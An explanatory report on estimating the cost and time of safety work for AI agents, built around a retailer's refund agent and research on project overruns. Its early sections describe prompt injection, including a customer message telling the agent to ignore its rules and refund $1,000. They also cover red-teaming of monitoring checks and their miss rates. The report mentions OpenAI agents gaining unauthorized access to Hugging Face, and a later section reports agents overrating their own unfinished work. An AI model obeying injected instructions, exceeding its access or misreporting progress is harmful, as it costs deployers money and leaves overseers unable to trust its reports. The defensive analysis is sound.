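# Forecasting the true cost and time of making AI agents safe to deploy

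## What does making an AI agent safe involve, and what does it cost?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a company's databases. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses each step. Typical tasks include settling a customer complaint, booking a table or changing a piece of software. Before an organization deploys an agent, it has to do safety work, which is everything that keeps the agent from causing serious harm: hazard analysis, training, permissions, testing, monitoring, review and incident response. Whoever approves the project wants an estimate of how much money and time the safety work will take before anyone has started it. It is not yet clear how far these estimates fall short, or whether the results of past projects can correct them.

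Two parties share the work of making an agent safe: the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which puts an agent built on that model to use. Sometimes one company is both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person usually has to act on it before it does any damage, but an agent may act without a person involved. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) attributes the difference to this autonomy rather than to the model, which can be the same in both. So a model that is safe enough in a chat window may not be safe enough with a company's payment credentials. *Agent Security RFI* adds that a chatbot's output reaches another system only when a human copies it over, whereas networked agents feed one another and write to shared memory, so one compromised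 agent can plant instructions for the rest. Agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An advocacy group has since sued, as reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

### A refund agent, from first analysis to retesting

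An online retailer might want an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and, if the claim is valid, refunds the money through the payments system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

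The work starts with hazard analysis. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and autonomous vehicles that looks for danger in the interactions between parts as well as in broken parts. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then restates each value as a possible loss. The analyst then asks which behaviour could cause that loss and whether the loss matters enough to deserve a requirement. For example, a retailer whose agent issues refunds values not paying twice. The agent might pay twice by retrying a payment call that timed out, so the requirement is one refund per item, whether or not the earlier call appeared to fail. Software outside the agent then enforces the requirement on every tool call by blocking the call, requiring another call to go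 with it, letting it through, or asking a human.

Their own example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with a clinic appointment, and lets the nature of the appointment slip in the email to colleagues. Every tool worked as designed. Somebody had to imagine that case in advance, and it is hard to say beforehand how many hours of imagining are enough. (Doshi and colleagues have checked their approach in a formal model, not yet in a running product.)

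The next step is to limit the agent's permissions so that it can read orders and issue refunds but not see card numbers. OpenAI's guide recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether the change can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Order lookup rates low and issuing refunds rates high. In the forum post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer planning such an agent for Shopify stores proposed a hard cap at $200 or the order value, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a verifiable receipt for every action. A stricter measure is to isolate the agent in a sealed environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. If the retailer later adds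 exchanges and store credit, it will have to repeat part of this work.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the data an agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the agent's basic loop. The model receives its instructions, calls a tool, adds the result to its working memory and repeats the cycle. Trusted instructions and untrusted results end up in one stream of text, and nothing forces the model to respect the markers between them. A customer can therefore write a message telling the agent to ignore its rules and refund $1,000 (the example in OpenAI's guide), or hide the same instruction in an attached receipt.

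Defences against prompt injection vary widely in how much they slow an agent down, raise its running costs or reduce its usefulness. The filters and output checks in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) add about 2.1% to response time, but the filters cut the success of obvious attacks by 78% and of sophisticated ones by only 42%. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a heavier defence that replays parts of a task to find out whether outside text has changed the agent's behaviour. On harmless tasks, it raised the average running time from 17 to 38 seconds and made the models process two and a half times as much text, which is what providers bill for. Strict isolation can remove most of an agent's usefulness. In the tests in *AgentSys* (2026), a design named CaMeL stopped every attack but scored about 30% for usefulness on harmless tasks.

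Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. They also noticed that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside text. The retailer can't do this because its agent has to read what the customer wrote.

Testing comes next, including red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account. Anthropic spent several months testing auto mode, an automated check that reviews each of the coding agent's actions in place of the user. For two of those weeks, an outside firm, Apollo Research, planted attacks in recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo tried again with additional attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of missed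 attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught, so fixes need testing too.

The retailer may want a person to decide whether risky actions go ahead. In OpenAI's developer tools, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the action. But people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of those they see. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a careful refund clerk would probably do better. Those reasons don't explain as easily why the testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty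 or more requests. A retailer that budgets for a clerk to approve every refund may get very little safety for the money.

After launch, monitoring software checks for unusual patterns, such as a burst of refunds to one card. When something goes wrong, someone has to stop the agent, cut off its access to payments, work out from the records which refunds were false, recover the money and tell the customers. The retailer can do this quickly only if it set up the record-keeping and the off switch beforehand.

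Test results also go out of date, because models and their automated checks change. Anthropic commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each against coding agents. With the automated checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic added that OpenAI had released a new version of its check the week before, which could change the results. A retailer that changes the model behind its refund agent, perhaps to save money, cannot assume that its earlier test results still hold.

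### Who pays, and for what

These costs come in three kinds. One-off work is mostly salaries. Running costs cover computing, human review and the honest requests that a safeguard wrongly refuses. (A safeguard is a specific protection, such as a filter, a permission limit or a monitor.) Delay is the time during which the finished agent waits for clearance and earns nothing. For the refund agent they fall roughly like this:

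| Task | Who does most of it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Deployer | One-off staff time |
| Permissions and isolation | Deployer | One-off, and again with each new tool |
| Defence against hidden instructions | Both | Computing, slower replies, lost usefulness |
| Testing and red-teaming | Both | One-off staff time, delay |
| Human approval | Deployer | Staff time for as long as the agent runs |
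| Monitoring | Both | Computing, wrongly refused requests |
| Incident response | Deployer, with the developer if the model is at fault | Irregular, sometimes large |
| Retesting | Both | Staff time and delay at each model change |

The cost of running a safeguard can change a lot in a short time. Anthropic built classifiers, small models that screen traffic, to stop people extracting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that such costs limited its use in practice. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one improved design cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. The team then added a first screen that needs very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges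 to the more demanding classifier. This reduced the extra computing to about 1% and wrongful refusals to 0.05%. For a retailer with 100,000 honest requests a month, those refusal rates would mean 50 requests wrongly refused instead of 380.

Staff time is less likely to shrink like that. Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that agents have made software work cheap to carry out, but that people are still needed to verify it and to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, an order system gains a new status, "expired", for orders that nobody paid for in time. Agents can quickly spread the change through the code, but someone still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives late or a refund is already under way. Wang and Liu present this as a theory that still needs testing. If it is right, checking will take up a growing share of every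 agent project.

The split of costs between developer and deployer also changes. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on several Claude Code plans for the computing that auto mode's check uses, and now bears that cost itself. Liability could shift more of the cost to developers. Liu reported that at the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for what their systems break.

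### Measuring a missed forecast

Suppose the retailer approves its refund agent on 1 March and sets aside $200,000 and ten weeks for the safety work. Those figures are the baseline estimate as of that date. The work actually costs $300,000 and takes sixteen weeks. The overrun ratio, which is the actual figure divided by the baseline, is 1.5 for cost and 1.6 for time. The ratio depends heavily on the date of the baseline. Measured against a revised budget of $280,000 from May, the cost ratio would be only 1.07.

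Suppose the retailer has records of ten similar projects, with cost ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.2 and 4.0 (the numbers are invented). Five of the ten finished at or below 1.3 times their baseline, so the P50, the budget with a 50% chance of being enough, is about $260,000. Eight finished at or below 1.7 times, so the P80, the budget with an 80% chance of being enough, is about $340,000. The original $200,000 would have covered two of the ten. A project like the last one would cost $800,000 at this scale, far more than the P80 budget.

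How much safety costs is a separate question from how accurately that cost was forecast. The first concerns what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost of a safe system over an equally useful one built without that care. A retailer that expects strict isolation to triple its computing bill, and then sees the bill rise to 3.1 times its original size, has forecast a large cost accurately. Another that allows two working days to tune a free filter and spends twenty has an overrun ratio of 10, even though the total cost is small. Forecasts can also be too high. A deployer that budgeted for the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers and then received the second version would have overestimated that cost by a factor of more than 20.

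No public dataset pairs planned with actual safety effort for AI agents. Research on defences gives incomplete information about the costs of even finished systems. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the largest group of papers discusses cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms. The figures that do exist don't carry over well from one setting to another. The survey reports 13.88 seconds per task for a defence named IPIGuard, but in the tests in *AttriGuard* (2026) the same defence took ten to a hundred times as long to run as an undefended agent, which amounted to more than a hundred seconds. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah of the network-equipment company Cisco, 2026) does address forecasting. It argues that the usual ways of estimating the size of software work fail for AI projects, partly because teams can spend weeks retuning an agent that swings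 between reckless and useless. However, it relies on other people's findings, gives no planned and actual figures, and does not test the method it proposes instead.

We therefore have to infer the likely forecasting error from related evidence: overruns in software and IT projects, the cost of safety programmes in older industries, early reports from companies that run agents, and how well AI developers have kept to their own published safety plans.

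## Why do estimates come out too low?

An estimate for safety work can be too low because the planner is honestly optimistic, because the planner lowers the figure to win approval, or because somebody compared several estimates and picked a low one. All three causes can be present on a single project, and the accounts look much the same afterwards. But a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

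### Honest optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting a task. A planner can take the inside view, adding up the steps in the plan, or the outside view, looking at how long similar tasks took. They suggested that people lean on the inside view even when they know how earlier tasks went. They named the result the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better than similar past projects did. For the refund agent, a planner taking the inside view might allow two weeks for hazard analysis, one for permissions, five for testing and two for monitoring, for the total of ten weeks in the retailer's plan. That total leaves no time for a second round of testing if a fix lets a new attack through.

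In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for three submission dates: a best estimate, the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

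| Forecast | Average, in days from the call | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual result | 55.5 | |

That is an overrun ratio of about 1.6 against the best estimate. The true ratio is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. More than half of the students missed even the date they had given for the case where everything went wrong. A planner who budgets for a team's "worst case" estimate may therefore have much less protection than it seems.

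Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Estimates can be far too low and still rank projects in roughly the right order, which is why people hope to correct them with a multiplier.

The students had no funder to persuade, but they might have wanted to look good. Buehler and colleagues checked this in a second study by telling some participants that the researchers would compare predictions with results, which made no difference. Participants expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% confident of meeting their predicted dates, but met 37% of them. Engineers also consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take, according to a 1970 study that Buehler and colleagues cite. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists further studies of personal, academic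 and work tasks.

People don't learn from their past delays. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while forecasting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3% were problems that might come up, and 1% were problems they had met before. The students could remember missing earlier dates, but they blamed their own lateness on more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's. A safety team could easily do the same by blaming its last delay on a model update in the middle of testing. Models are updated regularly, so the next project will probably face an update too.

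One remedy is to have planners use their past results, but in a further experiment this worked only when they also had to apply those results to the task at hand. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. A control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, and were about as optimistic as the control group. A third group also had to work out when they would finish this exercise if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time, against 29% of the control group.

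However, the typical miss was about two days in all three groups. The third group had no overall bias because its members were too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Removing the bias helps a company with thirty agent projects because its total budget comes out about right, but it helps a company with one project much less.

One objection to treating optimism as a general law is that people often overestimate how long short tasks take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses Vierordt's law, which dates from 1868 and holds that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The law concerns the perception of time, so it applies only loosely to project plans. If it does apply, a team may allow too much time for a permission change and too little for three months of red-teaming, and the extra time allowed for small jobs will not cover the overrun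 on the large one.

Outsiders also make mistakes. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when members of the control group would finish the computer exercise. The observers guessed 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long. The students' own predictions had been 1.3 days too short, and the observers were no more accurate overall. So a retailer that asks somebody outside the team for the estimate should expect a higher number, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

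Estimates may come out too low partly because people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Even someone who relies faithfully on experience would then forecast too little. The evidence from the computer exercise, if anything, suggests the opposite. Students recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but they finished this exercise roughly three to five days before it, so trusting their memories would have made them too pessimistic. However, they were recalling dates, and the hours a task took may be harder to recall. A company can avoid relying on memory by logging the hours it spends on safety work.

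A more basic limit is that the experiments measured when people finished, not money or hours of work. An exercise that needed one hour took students almost a week because they had other things to do. Safety work is delayed in much the same way, since engineers have other duties and outside testers have queues, but the experiments are weaker evidence about its cost.

### Low figures given on purpose

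A planner who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to keep the estimate low. Researchers call it strategic misrepresentation when someone knowingly gives too low an estimate to win approval or funds. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes the best-known case that this happens. It compares estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. The baseline is the estimate at the time of the decision to build, because decision-makers relied on that figure. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. The average was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

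Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought incentives were a more likely cause of low estimates than honest error or optimism. Forecasters had learned, they suggested, that low estimates get projects started and that the penalties for being wrong are small. They rejected honest error for two reasons. If forecasters were just making mistakes, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimated. And if they lacked data or experience, their estimates would improve as they gained both, but the overruns were about as large as they had been 10, 30 and 70 years earlier. Optimism could explain a bias in one direction, but they found it hard to believe that a whole profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without noticing.

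Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had some direct testimony from interviews that the planning scholar Martin Wachs had conducted with officials, consultants and planners who worked on American transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy superiors. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering a project's costs and raising its passenger numbers to please a local elected official. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof that lying is the main cause.

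They describe promoters who leave safety and environmental costs out of the first estimate, because the project is more likely to survive without them, and then add them gradually. Defenders of the forecasts reply that a project with more safety features is a different project. On this view, it is unfair to compare the final cost of Los Angeles's Blue Line light railway with the original estimate, because the city added safer crossings and new fences at substantial cost. The same dispute can arise over agent projects. A team might win approval with a single budget line for "testing" and later ask for isolation, monitoring and a reviewer on every shift. Whether that is an overrun or a new project depends on whether anyone wrote down at the start what "safe enough to deploy" would mean.

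Honest people can fail to learn from their mistakes, so 70 years without learning is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. The Waterloo students knew they were usually late and stayed optimistic anyway. A railway forecaster may also wait a decade to see a result, and may have changed jobs by then. Wachs's interviews are better evidence because they are about what forecasters actually did.

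If planners are deliberately lowering their estimates, their incentives have to change. Reminding them of past overruns won't help, because they already know about them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that the institution proposing a project share financial responsibility with the one approving it, and that planners be rewarded for realistic estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would even consider criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. In safety work, however, a product team that must pay for its own overrun can also stay within budget by testing less, so the retailer would need to finalize the list of required tests before making the team pay.

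### Picking the lowest estimate

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied directly to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. They showed that honest, unbiased forecasts can still produce systematic overruns. Even if forecasting errors cancel out across all proposed projects, decision-makers prefer projects that look cheap, and some look cheap because the forecaster guessed low. The projects that go ahead therefore include a disproportionate share of underestimates. Nobody learns the true cost of the rejected projects, so the overestimates among them never offset the recorded overruns. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse.

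In a simple case, the retailer asks five security firms to bid for the refund agent's safety work, which will cost $200,000 whichever firm does it. Each bid is an honest estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of $60,000 (30%), and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of five such bids is on average 1.163 standard deviations, or about $70,000 (35%), below the true cost. The retailer should therefore expect a winning bid of about $130,000, and the work will cost 1.54 times that.

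| Number of bids | Expected lowest bid | True cost divided by that bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $166,000 | 1.20 |
| 3 | $149,000 | 1.34 |
| 5 | $130,000 | 1.54 |
| 10 | $108,000 | 1.86 |

In practice some firms really are cheaper, so part of a low bid is a true saving. The software researcher Magne Jørgensen has a formula that allows for this. As Jørgensen (2013), in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, sets it out, the expected shortfall, as a share of the average bid, is

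(1 − *r* × *s*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the firms' estimated and actual effort, *s* is the spread of the actual figures divided by the spread of the estimates, and *w* is the chosen bid divided by the average bid. In the five-bid example the actual cost does not vary, so *s* is zero, *w* is 0.65 and the shortfall is 35%, as before. In Jørgensen's own example, *r* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and the client picks a bid at half the average. The shortfall is (1 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 35% again. If the average bid were $200,000, the client would sign for $100,000 and should expect the work to cost $170,000, which is still less than the average bid.

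Jørgensen also reports a field test in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*. He and his colleagues invited 35 software companies to bid for the same project and hired four to build it separately. The three companies they chose wholly or partly on price overran by 130% to 174%. The one they chose mainly for competence overran by 15%, although its price was more than seven times that of the cheapest. Four companies is a small sample, but overruns of that size suggest that the cheap bidders were optimistic as well as unlucky. Bidders with relevant experience had asked, on average, for about 60% more than those without it. Low bids may therefore come from the firms that understand the job least, which is worrying for a retailer that cannot judge the safety work it is buying.

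A company can make the same mistake without holding an auction. If it has five ideas for agents and approves the one with the lowest estimated safety cost, that estimate may be the lowest partly because it is too low.

Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that responding to overruns with a stricter approval threshold makes the bias larger, because a project then needs a luckier estimate to pass. Adding the same percentage to every estimate helps the company set aside a more realistic total, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the company picks the same projects. Estimates are still useful for choosing projects, because the selected ones are better on average than a random draw.

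Relying less on the lowest bid helps. Jørgensen advises clients to shortlist two or three providers on competence alone, ask only those for bids, and compare the bids with an independent estimate. He would reject any bid far below the average unless the bidder can explain it. In the five-bid example, the average of the bids is right on average, with a standard deviation of about 13%, compared with 30% for a single bid. Jørgensen also warns clients against revealing their budget or describing the work as a "minor extension", since both pull estimates down.

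It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes, because optimism, lying and selection can all produce overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noticed that most American road funding is allocated by formula, while rail projects more often have to win votes or grants. The smaller overruns on roads fit the theory that promoters lie when they have to compete. They fit selection equally well, since competition means that someone is choosing between estimates. The thesis students had no rivals and no approval to win, but they were still late, so optimism alone can evidently make estimates too low, at least for dates. An agent project inside a company has optimistic engineers, a sponsor who wants approval and a committee choosing between proposals, so more than one of the three causes is probably at work.

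### Estimates about AI tools, and estimates by them

Planners now have to guess how much AI tools will speed up the work, and they can also ask an AI system for the estimate.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial that the research organization METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in code they already knew. They expected the AI tools of early 2025 to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. METR later studied newer agents, and its raw results suggested that developers now worked faster with them. It could not give a firm figure because of who had chosen to take part and because its time measurements were unreliable.

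The tools have changed too much for the 19% slowdown to be used in a budget today. The forecasting error is more likely to persist, because skilled people doing familiar work were wrong about whether a tool would help them at all. A team that cuts testing hours from its safety plan in advance because it expects AI to do most of the work is making the same kind of guess. With current tools, the team could also underestimate how much AI will help. A small timed trial on the team's own tasks would be better than guessing in either direction.

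In a test published in October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three AI agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then had the agents do the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. The tasks covered coding, office software, web research and automated research. Most forecasts were too high.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss, in either direction | Median forecast | Median actual time |
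|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 15 min | 13 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 15 min | 10 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 15 min | 6 min |

This is the opposite of the planning fallacy, but the experiment does not support treating an AI's estimate as a safe upper limit for safety work. The agents were predicting their own running time, mostly on jobs that took minutes, and had nobody to persuade. An estimate for safety work has to cover months of other people's time, including the wait for an outside red team and the argument over whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Estimates also depend on who is assumed to be doing the work. In an earlier round of tests, Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled human than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. A question about how long the testing will take is therefore ambiguous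 unless it specifies who will do it.

A planner also can't correct these forecasts by dividing them by a constant. Forecasts from Fable 5.1 and Astra were on average only about 1.3 and 1.4 times too high, but individual forecasts typically missed by a factor of almost three. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let agents read the documentation or try out the program before forecasting, Sol's estimates grew longer and neither of the two models they tested became consistently more accurate.

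Agents may also misjudge how much work is left. In the same early tests, two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overrated their own programming work by an average of 20 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, but on one especially hard task it and Sol both estimated their scores at around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. If an agent writing the tests for a refund system reports that it is nearly finished, the retailer should check the tests before moving the launch date.

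An AI system can still help with an estimate, such as by listing steps the plan has left out. But a model given only the plan has little except the inside view to work from, so the planner would have to supply records of finished projects. A manager who asks five models for a figure and takes the lowest also introduces the same selection bias as in the five-bid example. Averaging the answers would remove that bias, but not any error the models share.

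## How far do software and IT projects overrun?

Of the fields where researchers have compared planned and actual costs for thousands of projects, software is the closest to agent work. A typical IT project finishes at about its approved budget, but the average overrun is large because a minority of projects cost several times their planned cost.

Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* concluded from older surveys that 60% to 80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30% to 40%. Most of the surveys were small, so they could easily miss rare, extreme overruns or include one that distorted the average.

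Bent Flyvbjerg, who led the transport study described earlier, has since helped assemble much larger collections. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) analysed 1,471 IT projects worth $241 billion in *Double Whammy*. About 80% came from budget forms that US federal agencies file with the White House, and the rest from private organizations and government auditors. The average cost overrun was 27%, but few projects were close to that. 77% of projects finished between 30% under budget and 48% over, with an average overrun of only 3.6%. Another 17% went above that range, with an average overrun of 197%.

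Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US agencies and half from firms. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. According to an *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget, and 495 (11%) cost more than double their estimate. The paper's figure of 26.5% for projects that cost more than double is a share of those that went over budget, not of all projects.

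*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg and four co-authors, compares IT with 22 other kinds of project. Its data cover 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, according to Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild*. Only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18% of the IT projects went over by more than half, and those overran by 453% on average, or about five and a half times their estimates in total cost. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner had earlier published almost the same figures, 18% and 447%, which are quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

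| Source | Projects | Average cost overrun | Projects with large overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moløkken and Jørgensen | Review of surveys | 30–40% | |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,471 | 27% | 17% were more than 48% over |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) | 4,677 | 80% | 11% were more than 100% over |
| *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* | 5,360 | | 18% were more than 50% over |

If 18% of projects overrun by an average of 453%, they add about 82 percentage points to the average for all projects, which is roughly the whole 80% average in the 2022 data. If the two collections are as similar as they look, the other projects' overruns and savings must nearly cancel out.

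The three large collections share authors and probably many projects, so they are not independent evidence. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report results from the Dutch researchers Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, which are better corroboration. At one large organization, the average overrun across 867 projects was 286%, although the median project came in 38% under budget.

### How slowly the tail thins

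A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are far more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg's group describes the tail of IT overruns with a power law. Among the projects whose overrun ratio has passed a threshold *m*, the share whose ratio *X* is above some higher value *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* sets how fast the tail thins. In the 2022 data, the best fit has *m* = 2 and *a* = 1.3. (The paper gives 2.3 because the exponent in its version of the formula is one higher.) With these values, about 41% of the projects that cost more than double their estimate should cost more than four times it, and 12% more than ten times. Each time *x* doubles, the share falls by a factor of about 2.5. Under a bell curve, each doubling would cut the share by a larger factor than the last.

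The three papers give quite different values of *a*. This table applies each value to projects that have already doubled their budget:

| Value of *a* | Over 4 times | Over 10 times | Over 20 times | Over 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (2013) | 23% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 1.3 (2022) | 41% | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.92 (2025, as Percival reports it) | 53% | 23% | 12% | 2.7% |

If *a* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. Suppose *a* is exactly 1 and 1,024 projects with the same original budget each cost more than twice that budget. About 512 of them will cost between two and four times the budget, 256 between four and eight times, 128 between eight and sixteen times, and so on. The first group costs at least 512 × 2 = 1,024 budgets in total, the second at least 256 × 4 = 1,024, and each later group also at least 1,024. There are about ten groups, so the average project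 costs at least ten budgets. With a million projects there are about twenty groups, and the average is at least twenty budgets. The average keeps rising as more projects are added.

When *a* is above 1, each group adds less than the one before, and the average settles at *a* × *m*/(*a* − 1). For the 2022 fit, that is 8.7 times the budget among projects that at least double their budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg seem to have been mistaken when they wrote in 2013 that their outliers had no expected value. With their own *a* of 2.1 and threshold of 1.48, the formula gives an average of 2.8 times the budget, close to the 3.0 they observed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that the average IT overrun does not exist, based on the far end of the tail, where the fitted *a* drops below 1 but there are far fewer projects to fit. The case for an infinite average therefore depends mostly on the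 2025 estimate of 0.92, which is not far below 1.

Even a finite average can be very unstable. The 1,748 private-sector projects in the 2022 data had a mean cost-to-budget ratio of 1.4. One of them, a small job to customize a workflow system, was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. Without it, the mean would be about 1.24.

This is a problem for a rule such as "add 20%". Suppose a company plans 100 projects at $200,000 each and holds a 20% reserve of $4 million. On the 2025 figures, 59 of the projects would need no reserve. Another 18 would overrun by an average of 453%, or about $16 million in total, which is four times the reserve. If *a* really is 1 or less, raising the percentage to match past averages will not fix the rule permanently, because the average will tend to rise as more projects finish.

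The power law describes the data reasonably well, but it may not be the true curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ran two tests and found no significant difference between the 2022 data and a power law (p = 0.18 and 0.27). They also found that the power law fitted better than a lognormal distribution, which is also lopsided but always has a finite average. However, Little had earlier found that a lognormal curve described schedule overruns in 106 projects at one company. The two curves differ most among the rarest and largest overruns, where there is least data.

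Delays have a thinner tail than costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects and found an *a* of 2.3 for those that finished more than 8% late. On that fit, about 0.6% of these late projects would take over ten times as long as planned. By comparison, about 3% of projects that go over budget would cost over ten times as much as planned. The projects with extreme costs in the 2013 data were only 68% late on average, perhaps because managers add staff to troubled projects, or because organizations abandon very late projects before they can enter the data.

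### Chain reactions between components

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. Changing one part may require changes to the parts connected to it, and then to the parts connected to those. They compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand next to one another.

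They tested the idea in a computer simulation of a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no dependencies, 150 had between one and five each, and two had 25 and 75, because studies of real company systems had found a few components with very many connections. In each of 5,000 runs, the program picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every size equally likely. Each component connected to it then overran by the same amount, and the overrun kept spreading until it reached components with no further connections. The tail of the total costs was roughly consistent with a power law, with *a* around 1.5.

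The simulation shows that chain reactions could produce a fat tail even if no single component's overrun follows a power law, but it is weak evidence that they do so in real projects. Its upper limit of 280 came from the worst whole project in the data but was applied to a single component. In the simulation, overruns also spread between components at full strength, and no manager intervened. The simulated power law began at about 29 times the budget, whereas the real one began at twice the budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects.

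An agent's safety work has dependencies of this kind. Changing the model requires new tests, and fixing a problem found in those tests could then change the agent's permissions or monitoring. A plan that estimates the cost of each task separately leaves out this repeated work.

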